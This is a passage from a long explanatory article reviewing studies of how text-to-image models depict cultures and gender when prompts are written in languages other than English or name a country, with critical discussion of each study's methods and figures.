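The ranking agrees with the earlier studies. AltDiffusion, which had the broadest multilingual training, followed the prompt's meaning most closely. But its images followed the language more for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among its training languages. Turkish wasn't either, but Holtermann and colleagues don't report the same effect for it. FLUX.1-dev, an earlier model from the company that recommends native-language prompts, had strongly negative scores for Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

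The paper's main finding is that every model except AltDiffusion has a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. The study calls a tendency strong if its median score falls in the lowest quarter of the 98 combinations of seven models and 14 languages, so about 25 combinations had to qualify, however weak the effect was overall. The finding shows that the lowest scores are not confined to one or two models, but not that the effect is large.

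How well the encoder handles a language seems to matter more than the language's script. Script can't be the whole explanation, since Finnish uses the Latin alphabet. The scores for Chinese also correlated much more strongly with those for Korean (0.7) than with those for Japanese (0.3), although written Japanese uses many Chinese characters.

The results held up when the researchers changed parts of the method. Two other embedding models, including one trained on images alone, gave similar patterns. In a smaller test with seven languages, the researchers replaced the people with houses, and the scores correlated at 0.876 with those for people.

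### Inside the encoder

Holtermann and colleagues also tested where in the text encoder the prompt's language takes effect. They stopped the encoder after every fourth layer, passed the unfinished representation to the image model, and scored the result. They did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky-3, in all the languages except English.

Images from the early layers had scores only slightly below zero, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion. The scores became more negative in later layers. In Kandinsky-3, scores for the European languages moved back toward zero from about layer 20, while scores for most of the Asian languages became still more negative.

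The general decline is hard to interpret. Images from early layers are often close to visual noise, which should not resemble a German any more or less than it resembles a typical result of a Finnish prompt. Scores near zero may therefore mean only that the images do not yet have recognizable content. The split in Kandinsky-3 is better evidence, because an encoder extracts most of the meaning in its later layers. The encoder seems to have eventually captured the meaning of the European prompts, but for most of the Asian languages it seems to have captured mainly that the text was foreign.

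### Do people see the same thing?

To check the SoS score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best-fitting culture for each of 450 images. They had five options: the culture named in the prompt, one associated with the prompt language, and three picked at random. The SoS score matched their majority vote in 74.0% of cases, slightly less often than CLIPScore (78.2%). Without the English prompts, the SoS score matched more often than CLIPScore (79.1% versus 76.3%). When the SoS score indicated that an image reflected the culture associated with the prompt language rather than the one named in the prompt, the annotators agreed 94.8% of the time.

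This supports using the score to decide between two candidates, but it doesn't show that the images were recognisably Finnish or Chinese. The annotators had no "none of these" option and were told to choose even if they were unsure or the image contained no person. Someone who sees a snowy forest and has to pick from Finland, Germany, Senegal, Qatar and Peru will pick Finland, but the same forest could be in Canada or Russia. Nobody from Finland took part, so the choices also reflect what outsiders expect Finland to look like.

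### Snow, blood and butterflies

Holtermann and colleagues had a model describe every image in detail, then looked for words that were unusually frequent for one language. Although the prompts asked for people, images from Finnish prompts often showed snowy forests, and more than 68% of the descriptions of Stable Diffusion's images for Finnish mentioned trees. For Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia's government, the descriptions of more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images included words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush".

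Other associations have no obvious link to the culture. The word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of 24.7% of the images that Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts, and prompts in Japanese, Korean and Arabic also produced people with scars and blood. For Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic, over 30% of the descriptions of Kandinsky-3's images contained words such as "butterflies", "fantastical" and "dreamlike". This imagery is more likely to be what the model produces when it can't process the prompt than a stereotype of any one culture, because it appears for languages as different as Hindi, Korean and Amharic.

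These figures rely on the describing model, which seems to have been accurate. A person checked its distinctive words on 300 images, and 96.4% of the words it had used were correct.

To check how often the associations were stereotypes, the researchers compared the frequent words with SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities. Words from FLUX.1-dev's images for Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China, while those from the Finnish images covered none of Finland's. Neither result measures stereotyping well. The list for China includes "red", "bright", "clear" and "short", which could describe almost any set of images. The list for Finland has only one entry, "sauna", so other stereotypes, such as snow in every image, would not be counted.

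In AltDiffusion's images, the prompt language more clearly brought in a recognisable culture, but not the one the prompt asked for. Despite the model's good average, more than 16% of the descriptions for Hindi prompts mentioned a saree, although nearly all of those prompts named a nationality other than Indian.

### Why other tests find neutral images

Shi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since prompts in a local language often produced culturally neutral or English-biased images. But the two studies used different kinds of prompts. The plain captions in CultureBench describe objects and name no culture, while the prompts of Holtermann and colleagues describe people and name a culture that usually conflicts with the language. The studies also share only three models, AltDiffusion, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

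The measures differ even more. Shi and colleagues' judges had to identify the right culture from a single image, and could answer that the culture was unrecognisable. The SoS score records only which of two averages an image is closer to. Kandinsky-3 typically responds to a Hindi prompt with a portrait surrounded by butterflies. This image would count as following the language, but no judge would identify it as Indian from the butterflies. Language can therefore change an image a good deal without making its culture identifiable.

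The models that appear in both studies fit this reading. SDXL's images followed the prompt language most, with the lowest reported mean score of −0.048, yet the judges could place only 9.36% of its images from plain captions, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. AltDiffusion followed the language least, and the judges placed 23.05% of its images. If following the language meant showing its culture, SDXL should have done better than AltDiffusion, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

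A similar difference explains how Stable Diffusion 2.1 got all ten languages right in the test by Ventura and colleagues. They averaged over many images before choosing the closest culture, so a slight but consistent tilt toward Russia was enough for a correct answer, even if most of the individual images could have come from anywhere. They also translated only one word of the prompt and left the rest in English, which the model could interpret.

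The SoS study has a further limitation for someone following the FLUX.2 advice. It shows whether the prompt's language or the country it names tends to have more influence when the two conflict, but not whether writing in German adds anything when the prompt already asks for a German person. Many people also write in Finnish simply because they speak it. Holtermann and colleagues argue that how much the language should affect the image depends on the request. A prompt for the house of the president could reasonably produce a different building in each language, but a medieval knight should look the same in all of them.

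All seven models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the influence of language may well be smaller now. In the six recent systems that Lyu and colleagues tested, switching from English to Chinese changed none of the cultural values shown in the images by more than 0.09 on average, on a scale from −1 to +1. Better encoders would probably reduce the influence of language, since a model that handles "un salotto" as well as "a living room" is less likely to produce an Italian room just because the prompt is in Italian.

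## What else gets worse when the prompt is not in English?

Prompting in a language other than English can also make pictures worse in ways largely unrelated to the culture they show. The picture may not match the prompt, or it may match but show stronger stereotypes about gender, age or class than an English prompt would produce. The first problem can hide the second, because a picture that doesn't match the prompt rarely contains the stereotype researchers are looking for.

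### How far the gap in understanding has closed

Image models can also struggle with simple words when the prompt is not in English. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) compared pictures of things such as a dog, an aeroplane and a face across languages including Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian, and found that success varied considerably by language and model. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) reported good results in Spanish and French for DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0. But FLUX.1 did poorly in Chinese, and FLUX.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 were weak in Japanese, possibly because their text encoders supported only English.

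The best systems now do almost as well with Chinese prompts as with English ones. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, each in a Chinese and an English version. A judge model, trained on more than 130,000 images scored by people with art degrees, rated each picture on up to 56 criteria, from anatomy to the accuracy of written text. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first in both languages, with 64.7 out of 100 in Chinese and 65.2 in English. The models fell into the same five tiers in both languages.

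The leader's scores are better evidence than the stable tiers, because the tiers would look the same if every model lost a few points in Chinese. Chinese is also a favourable case, since half of the 18 models come from Chinese companies. The prompts were unusually clean, because language models drafted the two versions together and professional artists then revised them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models would follow a hastily typed request in Hindi.

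### Translate the prompt, or train on more languages?

To handle a prompt in Hindi, developers can translate it into English before generating the image, train the image model on captions translated into Hindi, or train it on English captions alone and hope that a multilingual encoder carries the learning over to Hindi. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) was one of the first papers to compare these approaches, and it named the shortage of good captions in other languages as a primary obstacle.

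Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) argue against translating the prompt because it takes extra time and computing power and can lose meaning. Their example is the Dutch word "gezellig", which combines cosiness, conviviality and belonging and has no direct English equivalent. Their model, NeoBabel, works directly from prompts in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. They report that it handles prompts 2.8 times as fast as a system that translates first, with 59% less memory.

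To train it, they started from Gemma 2, a language model that already handled many languages. They took existing image collections, had another model write detailed English captions for most of the images, and machine-translated many of the captions into the other five languages. This turned 39 million image-caption pairs into 124 million.

NeoBabel was tested on m-DPG, a set of long descriptive prompts machine-translated from English and then checked by people. The score measures how well the picture matches the description, and the maximum is 1.

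| Prompt language | NeoBabel | BLIP3-o 8B | Janus Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Dutch | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Persian | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

BLIP3-o and Janus Pro also build on multilingual language models, but they were trained to generate images mainly from English captions. Janus Pro's images hardly match Hindi and Persian prompts. A language model that can process Persian is therefore not enough if the part that generates images was never trained on Persian captions.

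These scores suggest that native training works better than giving Persian prompts to a model trained on English captions, but they don't show that it works better than translation. If a good translation let Janus Pro perform near its English score of 0.84, a Persian speaker would get a better match by translating the prompt for Janus Pro than by using NeoBabel, which scores 0.65. The test also can't measure what translation loses, because prompts first written in English are unlikely to depend on hard-to-translate words like "gezellig".

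NeoBabel's training data has the same weakness because its captions were also translated from English. A Dutch caption contains "gezellig" only if the translation software produced that word, so the model learns Dutch words for what the English captions already described. In AIhub's *An AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026), Cees Snoek, one of NeoBabel's researchers, calls culturally specific images the next step and says they require culture-specific data.

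The same article gives a Dutch prompt for a table and a bear as an example of mistranslation. The Dutch word for bear is "beer", which most image generators get wrong. But translation software would probably translate it correctly, so a generator that puts a glass of beer on the table has more likely treated the Dutch word as English. Translating the prompt would prevent that mistake.

Derakhshani and colleagues also measured how closely the pictures from each language matched those from the same prompt in English. On the embedding model more sensitive to layout, NeoBabel scored 0.61 and BLIP3-o 8B scored 0.45. A close match is good for people who write in Persian because it is their language, but it also means that writing the prompt in Persian does little to make a living room look Iranian.

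### Gender in nine languages

A model can follow prompts in a language accurately and still generate stereotyped images of people. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), using portraits of people in 150 occupations and people described by 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious". They machine-translated the English prompts into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and native speakers corrected the translations. Five multilingual models, including AltDiffusion, MultiFusion and the more recent CogView4, generated 100 images per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total.

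An image classifier then labelled each face as male or female. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how far the split was from even:

bias = |share of faces that look female − 0.5|

If 90 of 100 accountants look male, the female share is 0.1 and the bias is 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, and a model that chose at random would still score about 0.04, because 100 coin flips rarely split evenly. The final score is the average over all prompts. All-female nurses and all-male accountants count as equally biased, and the ideal is an even split for every occupation in every country. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that other ideals are valid.

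Grammar seems a likely cause of differences between prompt languages. The English word "doctor" leaves the person's gender open, while the German "Doktor" is grammatically masculine but is also the default when the gender is unknown. Starting from the same random noise, MultiFusion produced nearly identical pictures for the two words, except that the person's apparent gender changed.

The full results don't fit that explanation, because bias varied between languages without a clear link to grammatical gender. It was substantial even in Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender, and MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both have masculine and feminine nouns. The word "magnifies" in the paper's title is therefore too simple. English prompts were biased too, and changing the prompt language can reduce bias, as switching from Spanish to French does,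 or increase it. Users can't easily predict which will happen.

### What neutral wording improves, and what it costs

Friedrich and colleagues also tried to avoid gendered nouns. They replaced "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" and translated that phrase into each language. This lowered the bias substantially on average, with the largest improvements for French and for AltDiffusion, but the bias stayed far above the level expected from chance.

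The longer wording also made the models less reliable. MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 pictures with a visible face, up from 109. For CogView4, the number rose from 100 to 106. The pictures matched the original request slightly less well, as measured by CLIP.

Part of that loss is a change of composition. A description of someone's work tends to produce a person at work with plenty of background, while a job title produces a portrait. The researchers compared both kinds of picture with the original portrait prompt, so a good picture of an accountant at a desk could lose points for showing too little face. That change would be a problem for anyone who needs a headshot, though it might suit an article about accountancy.

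The German tests also included the gender star, a recent convention that merges the masculine and feminine forms of a noun, as in "Doktor\*in". It produced slightly less bias than either the masculine noun or the long description, but it often changed a man into a woman and seldom the reverse. The encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and the star itself seems to have little effect. The model probably reads the word as a feminine noun, which offsets a tendency to show men but could worsen a tendency to show women.

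Stating the gender worked far better. Prompts with feminine nouns produced almost only women, even for occupations that the models otherwise depicted as male. This resembles what happened when Basu and colleagues added country names to prompts. In both cases, the models could follow a clear instruction but fell back on a default without one.

A model can also get a low bias score because its images have little to do with the prompt. In languages that a model didn't officially support, the scores were close to those of a coin flip, but the images were almost random, so the scores don't show that the model represents women fairly in jobs such as accountancy. Getting 100 visible faces sometimes took thousands of attempts. Holtermann and colleagues found images of forests, butterflies and blood in similar cases.

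### The same kind of story in Korean

The models in the gender study are mostly small or old by current standards. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. It used 70 English and 70 Korean scenarios covering age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class. Each scenario describes two people without making clear who did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and one of them is struggling with it.

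The models turned each scenario into a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. One of four researchers then labeled each picture according to who it showed struggling. A picture of the grandfather struggling would count as biased, one of the grandson struggling as counter-biased, and one that didn't make clear who was struggling as neutral. The bias score is the share of all pictures labeled biased. In a trial on 390 pictures, the researchers almost always agreed, so having only one person label each picture is a minor concern.

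Scenarios written in Korean produced a higher share of biased pictures than those in English in 11 of the 12 combinations of four commercial models and three formats. The exception was Nano Banana Pro's comics, where the two languages were practically equal. The average difference was about 7 percentage points. The largest was 17.4 points, for Nano Banana 2's photographs, but that figure comes from 12 biased pictures out of 69 in English and 24 out of 69 in Korean. Because it is the largest of 12 differences, it probably overstates how much worse Korean is for that model.

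The score also ignores how often a model reversed the stereotype, which makes a difference for GPT Image 2. These are the results for photographs, with the counter-biased share calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Biased, English | Biased, Korean | Counter-biased, English | Counter-biased, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 23.1% | 36.2% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT Image 2 | 17.7% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
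| Nano Banana 2 | 17.4% | 34.8% | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 25.4% | 28.6% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

With English prompts, GPT Image 2 followed the stereotype only slightly more often than it reversed it, but with Korean prompts it produced 18 photographs that followed the stereotype and only one that reversed it. Nano Banana 2 produced fewer pictures that did neither when prompted in Korean, and the pictures that replaced them mostly followed the stereotype.

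### Is it the language or the story?

The English and Korean scenarios are not literal translations. The English grandfather is outside a Walmart trying to book an Uber, and the Korean one is outside an E-mart, a Korean supermarket, using KakaoTaxi. This makes the scenarios natural in both languages, but the setting changes along with the language. Some of the people may differ too, since one scenario involves a North Korean defector, who presumably appears only in the Korean set. A fairer test of language alone would also put the E-mart story in English.

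Results from language models make it less likely that the Korean scenarios themselves cause more stereotyping. When Park and colleagues asked for written stories, GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype in 33% of the English stories and 14% of the Korean ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed it in 27% of the English stories and 36% of the Korean ones. The effect of Korean therefore seems to depend on the model and on whether it is generating text or images.

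The two older open models in the study, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced almost no biased pictures in either language, mostly because they didn't follow the prompt. The same was true of the unsupported languages in the gender study. About 94% of the two models' pictures were neutral, and for Korean they sometimes produced Japanese-style images or unrelated pictures of food.

The commercial models' bias scores and the gender study measure social bias, not cultural bias. A picture could show a convincing E-mart and still stereotype the grandfather as the one who can't use the app. But Park and colleagues also describe cultural faults in the pictures for Korean scenarios, such as Western people and backgrounds, overly traditional East Asian imagery, and writing that mixed Korean with English, Japanese or Chinese. In some pictures, a character described as wearing a designer dress wore a wedding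 dress instead. The researchers don't count these faults by model, but they note that FLUX.1-dev and SDXL produced them especially often.

### Who should switch?

People who express themselves better in another language have the most reason to switch from English. With a leading system and a language as well supported as Chinese, the picture matches the request as well, or nearly as well, as it would with an English prompt. These users can also include words with no exact English equivalent, such as the Dutch "gezellig", though a commercial system may translate the prompt before the image model receives it.

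People who write good English have less to gain from switching languages only to make a picture more authentic. Some open models would miss most of a request in Hindi or Persian, and the Korean results suggest that even a system that interprets the prompt correctly may depict people more stereotypically. If the picture has to show a female accountant or a grandson who can't book a taxi, saying so in the prompt is safer than changing the language.

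## When does naming a culture produce stereotypes?

Naming a country usually makes a picture more recognisable, but the features that make it recognisable may not suit the scene. In *Back to the Communities*, researchers prompted Gemini for pictures of birthday parties in eight countries. Those for Ireland contained leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags. One Irish participant thought Gemini had taken the prompt to mean "an Irish-themed birthday party".

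A mild cultural prompt can produce stereotypes when the user means "in Ireland" as a location but the model treats it as a theme. As with the villas captioned "Italy", the word "Ireland" is probably more common in captions of St Patrick's Day parades than of ordinary birthday parties. For Mexico, the birthday pictures had decorations from the Day of the Dead, an autumn holiday. Mexican participants blamed Pixar's film *Coco*, and others in the study suspected tourist photographs and aid organisations' publicity. These are informed guesses, since the participants couldn't inspect Gemini's training data.

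### Traditional dress on the football pitch

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) measured how often something similar happens with clothing. DALL-E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro each made one picture for every pairing of 206 nationalities with five everyday activities, or 2,060 pictures in total. A typical prompt was "A candid photograph of a group of people from [country] jogging". Alsudais labelled a picture "traditional" if anyone in it wore traditional-looking clothing. Two of the activities were sports, and Alsudais also labelled those pictures "impractical" if someone taking part wore clothing unsuitable for the sport, such as a suit or a traditional costume.

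| Activity | Traditional clothing | Impractical clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% | not assessed |
| Drinking coffee in a coffee shop | 42.5% | not assessed |
| Playing football in a park | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Working at home on a laptop | 12.1% | not assessed |
| All | 28.4% | 15.9% |

The paper gives results by region rather than by country. Traditional clothing appeared in 70.4% of the pictures for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. In the cooking scenes, Nano Banana Pro showed traditional clothing for 19 of the 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It was also more common for poorer countries, at 53.3% for those the World Bank classes as low-income.

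The prompts differed only in the country they named, so the name must account for the regional differences in the pictures. Those differences alone don't show that the clothing is a stereotype, because a Saudi man in a thobe, a long robe, is an ordinary sight in a coffee shop. The sports pictures are better evidence, because few people anywhere play football in a robe or a suit. The newer model showed impractical clothing in 18.2% of its sports pictures, compared with 13.6% for DALL-E 3, although it showed traditional clothing less often overall.

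A single picture per combination is weak evidence about any one country. Alsudais made ten more football pictures for a country whose first ones had been both traditional and impractical, and nine of the ten were also both, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that country. But the image model may not be solely responsible, because Urman and colleagues found that prompt revision adds "thobe" and "palm" for Saudi Arabia regardless of subject type.

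Automatic scores did not reveal the problem. Alsudais had CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini rate how well each picture matched its prompt. For jogging, GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 77.8 out of 100 to pictures with traditional clothing and 69.1 to the rest. This comparison mixes countries, so some of the gap could arise because the scoring models recognise certain countries more easily. But when Alsudais removed the country from the text, GPT-4.1 mini and ALIGN gave slightly higher average scores to the pictures without traditional clothing. Both therefore seem to treat such clothing as a sign of nationality, even in pictures of jogging. A developer who used these scores to choose between two versions of an image model could pick the more stereotyped one.

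### Counting symbols in East and West

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) looked for a broader pattern. They took their title from *Orientalism* (1978), in which Edward Said argued that the West defines the East as its exotic opposite. They combined 11 subjects with 12 countries in short prompts such as "women in China" and generated one image per prompt with each of three models, 396 in all. The Western countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia. The "Eastern" countries were China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Egypt and Brazil, so "Eastern" here means non-Western.

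Four image-reading models counted the cultural symbols in each picture, such as ethnic clothing and religious buildings, and rated how modern it looked. Two experts checked 67 of the pictures and largely agreed with the models. The Eastern pictures averaged 4.02 cultural symbols and the Western ones 2.87.

The subject of the picture made a large difference. Pictures of Eastern women averaged 3.90 symbols, while those of Eastern men, Western women and Western men averaged about 2.4 or 2.5. Eastern and Western cities scored almost the same on an index that combined all the ratings. A high symbol count isn't necessarily a fault. A picture of an Indian festival without any cultural symbols would probably be wrong.

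The modernity ratings need more caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. The main text gives averages of 2.67 for Eastern pictures and 4.12 for Western ones on a scale from 1 to 5, a very large gap. A table in the same paper gives 0.42 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.7 and 3.1 on the five-point scale, and that difference is not statistically significant. Zhao and Liu attribute the discrepancy to averaging by country, but averaging by country can't change the overall averages when every country has the same number of pictures. Western women and men averaged 3.12 and 3.13, which fits the table, so the true gap is probably closer to half a point than to one and a half.

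Their tests for individual subjects also overstate statistical significance. They list 144 pictures per subject when there were only 36, apparently because they counted each picture once for each of the four models that rated it.

"English-Language Centrism" in the paper's subtitle refers to a contrast between countries, not prompt languages, since every prompt followed the same English template. Pictures for the United States and the United Kingdom averaged 1.48 political symbols, such as flags and government buildings, against 0.22 for the other ten countries. Zhao and Liu found this grouping only after looking at the results, and Australia doesn't fit it: although English-speaking, it averaged only 0.33 political symbols per picture.

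They interpret the flags as a sign that the models portray these two countries as political powers and the others as exotic cultures. A simpler explanation is that naming the United States, much like naming Ireland, may make the country the theme of the picture rather than just its location. Flags appeared even in pictures of ordinary people, and a flag behind a group of American students is a cliché too.

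### What the name replaces

Neither study generated pictures from prompts that left out the country, so they can't show how naming one changed the results. *Exposing Blindspots*, by Huichan Seo and colleagues, included that comparison. It covered China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and 36 subjects ranging from houses and staple foods to brides and farmers. Five open models, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generated the pictures. Prompts that named a country came in three versions, such as "Traditional house in Kenya", "Modern house in Kenya" and "House in Kenya".

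The researchers grouped similar images into clusters and compared how each country's pictures were spread across them, with a score of 1 meaning identical spreads. Pictures from prompts that named no country were closest to the American ones, at 0.892. Chinese and Korean pictures were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888, and Kenyan and Nigerian pictures scored 0.864. The published examples include Chinese scenes with Japanese features and safari imagery in Nigeria.

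The study then measured whether pictures looked traditional or modern, using the average embedding of each kind as a reference:

lean = similarity to the average traditional picture − similarity to the average modern picture

A negative score means that a picture looks more modern. Across the five models, average scores ranged from −0.05 to −0.10 for American pictures and from −0.04 to −0.08 for pictures whose prompts named no country. Both groups leaned significantly toward modern in every model.

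Among the other five countries, the only significant score was a traditional lean of 0.04 for Kenya in a version of FLUX.1. Every other score fell between −0.03 and 0.03. Naming these countries seems to have moved the pictures away from this modern default and roughly to the middle. If it had simply replaced the default with tradition, the scores should have been clearly positive.

The near-zero average is some evidence against the idea that naming a country always makes pictures old-fashioned, though it could also come from a mixture of thatched huts and glass towers. Images of houses, landmarks and religious rituals leaned traditional for most countries outside the United States. Images of clothing and sport leaned modern for every country, which seems to contradict Alsudais. But the two studies used different models, and *Exposing Blindspots* included no country from the Middle East or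 North Africa, where Alsudais found traditional clothing most often.

### Restyling a picture for a country

People can also try to fix a Western-looking picture afterwards with an image-editing model. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this with a single instruction, such as "Transform this image into the Chinese style", and the researchers inspected the results from two editors by eye. The editors kept the layout and poses, but clothing, buildings and signs, which would differ between countries, changed too little or became worse. The editors instead relied on superficial signals, such as a flag laid over the scene or a new colour palette. When the target was a country in Africa or Asia, people often kept their original skin tone and features. Pictures restyled for countries other than the United States often became drawings or paintings, while those for the United States stayed photographic.

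The wording may explain some of this. "Chinese style" often describes painting or furniture, so a painting is a reasonable response. But adding details about the period or setting reportedly made little difference in early trials.

In another test, the editors started with a plain green mannequin and added one element at a time: a capital city as the background, a sign in the local language, a typical food, modern clothes and traditional accessories. The signs often contained gibberish, and the pictures with accessories had the lowest image quality. Editors may therefore default to flags and colours partly because these are easier to produce than a legible sign or a correct headdress.

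Native raters' scores fell by an average of 44% over five rounds of editing, but much of that decline was probably ordinary damage from repeated editing rather than stereotyping. The scores combined cultural representation with general image quality, and they fell by about as much for the United States as for Nigeria. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the only editor whose scores held up, also changed the pictures least.

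### When the prompt rules the stereotype out

Stereotypes in early models often persisted even when the prompt asked for something else, so they were not just defaults. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that Stable Diffusion showed an Ethiopian man with a broken-down car and an American man with a shiny new one, though the prompts mentioned only nationality. When they tried to counter the association with poverty by prompting for "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", the model still produced a simple hut or a dilapidated building. Changing the house to a "mansion" didn't help. Calling the man "wealthy" put him in a suit but didn't change the house.

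A Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a suitable picture, so the web did contain such images. The model apparently associated "African" so strongly with poverty that a word such as "mansion" could not override it. This is a stronger case of stereotyping than the Irish birthday party, because that prompt did not rule out shamrocks.

The paper tested models from 2022, so its results may not hold for current ones. The researchers also deliberately presented striking examples instead of measuring how often such failures occurred. More recent evidence is less clear. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people from the Global South looked for harmful output, reports that pictures still showed poverty when prompts contained signs of high status. But its example is a boy studying high-school physics in the Indian state of Jharkhand, which is a much weaker signal of wealth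 than a mansion. In another example, a prompt about an Indian child playing at a construction site produced children working there. Both examples show hardship that the prompt didn't request, but neither shows a current model ignoring a plain request for wealth. Friedrich and colleagues found that models usually followed an explicit statement of gender, so using the prompt to counter a stereotype is still worth trying.

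### Who decides that a picture is worse?

*Back to the Communities* provides the most direct evidence of how people react to these pictures. Members of the research team and 16 other people judged 312 pictures, each evaluating those of their own country. They called nearly three quarters of the pictures stereotypical, and about half of the stereotypical ones also demeaning.

Swiss participants considered every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning. They said the pictures matched the idealised image that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan participants called 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning. The pictures showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. One participant objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025", and another worried that such pictures would keep tourists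 away.

Both groups were thinking about tourism, but the stereotypes they saw were very different. The Swiss stereotype is flattering and the Swiss helped create it, while the Ugandan one resembles pictures that outsiders have long used to raise money. Switzerland would score worse than Uganda on a measure that counted only stereotypes.

People from the same country also disagreed. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, but two men in the group did not. Irish participants living abroad minded the repeated pints of Guinness in the pictures more than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had put up with.

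Agreement about which pictures were stereotypical was 0.11 among Mexican participants, −0.06 among South Koreans and −0.35 among Nigerians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures are rough, because the groups had only three or four members and the measure can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Gemini sometimes produced unusually similar pictures for similar prompts, and the researchers suspect it was reusing stored results. If so, the pictures may have looked more repetitive than the underlying model would make them.

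### Typical or stereotyped?

Some of the features that these studies count are accurate, and users may want them. Someone who asks for a wedding in India presumably hopes to see Indian clothes, and a Swiss hotel might welcome the idealised Alps. A model that avoided every recognisable feature would return to its default. In a workshop for *Back to the Communities*, a South African participant felt that a picture of children in a Congolese village reflected everyday life in rural Africa. A British participant was troubled by how "regimented" the African children looked next to children exploring what seemed to be a museum.

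Whether a traditional feature is a stereotype therefore depends on how common it is among the people shown, in the situation shown. Alsudais suggests a framework that links activity, clothing and nationality, which could draw on existing collections such as ActivityNet, a set of videos of people doing many different activities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the men in Riyadh's coffee shops wear a thobe, but only 2% of the men playing football in its parks do. A model that shows thobes on 62% of the coffee drinkers and 3% of the footballers depicts what is typical. A model that shows them on 62% of both groups is about right for the coffee drinkers but stereotypes the footballers. A test that used only coffee shop images would not distinguish the two models.

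Such a comparison requires many pictures for each prompt, whereas Alsudais had one from each model, as did Zhao and Liu. It also requires suitable photographs to compare them with. Photographs taken at randomly chosen times and places in Riyadh would be much better than the results of an image search for "Saudi Arabia", because the search relies on the same kind of captions that probably caused the problem.

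Adding a counter-instruction would test how strong the model's association is. If specifying football kit removes the robes, users can easily fix the image. If the robes remain, the problem is closer to the one Bianchi and colleagues found with the mansion.

Showing things as often as they really occur would still not answer the Ugandan objection. Even if thatched huts are common in parts of Uganda, Ugandans could resent seeing them in every picture of their country. Raters therefore need to be asked both whether a picture is representative and whether they are content to be represented by it. If they had been asked only about stereotypes, the Swiss pictures would have looked like the greatest failure in the study.

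## What happens to a cultural prompt when the system rewrites it?

A person who asks a commercial system for "a lawyer in Finland" may get a lawyer on a snowy street without mentioning snow. The image model may have added the snow, or the system may have added it earlier, when revising the prompt. Most studies of cultural bias examine only the finished pictures, so they can't show which happened. Urman and colleagues also collected the revised prompts.

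### The WORLDVIEW audit

The WORLDVIEW benchmark starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a family". There are 20 for each of 14 topics, including housing, work, religion, politics and fashion. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid wording that assumes an American or Western European setting.

Each prompt also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there. The versions cover 15 languages, and some countries have prompts in more than one. Switzerland, for example, has prompts in German, French and Italian, and India has prompts in English and Hindi. The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. With the 280 neutral prompts, this makes 8,960 prompts.

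The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, to Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. GPT-Image lets developers choose the language model that revises the prompt, and the researchers picked a small one, gpt-5.4-nano, to save money. The GPT-Image results therefore apply to that combination of models, which may differ from what ChatGPT users get.

Some prompts produced no picture. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts for mainland China, 66% of those for Taiwan and 50% of those for Russia in Russian. When the political prompts were in English, it refused fewer than 17% for any country.

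### Translation along the way

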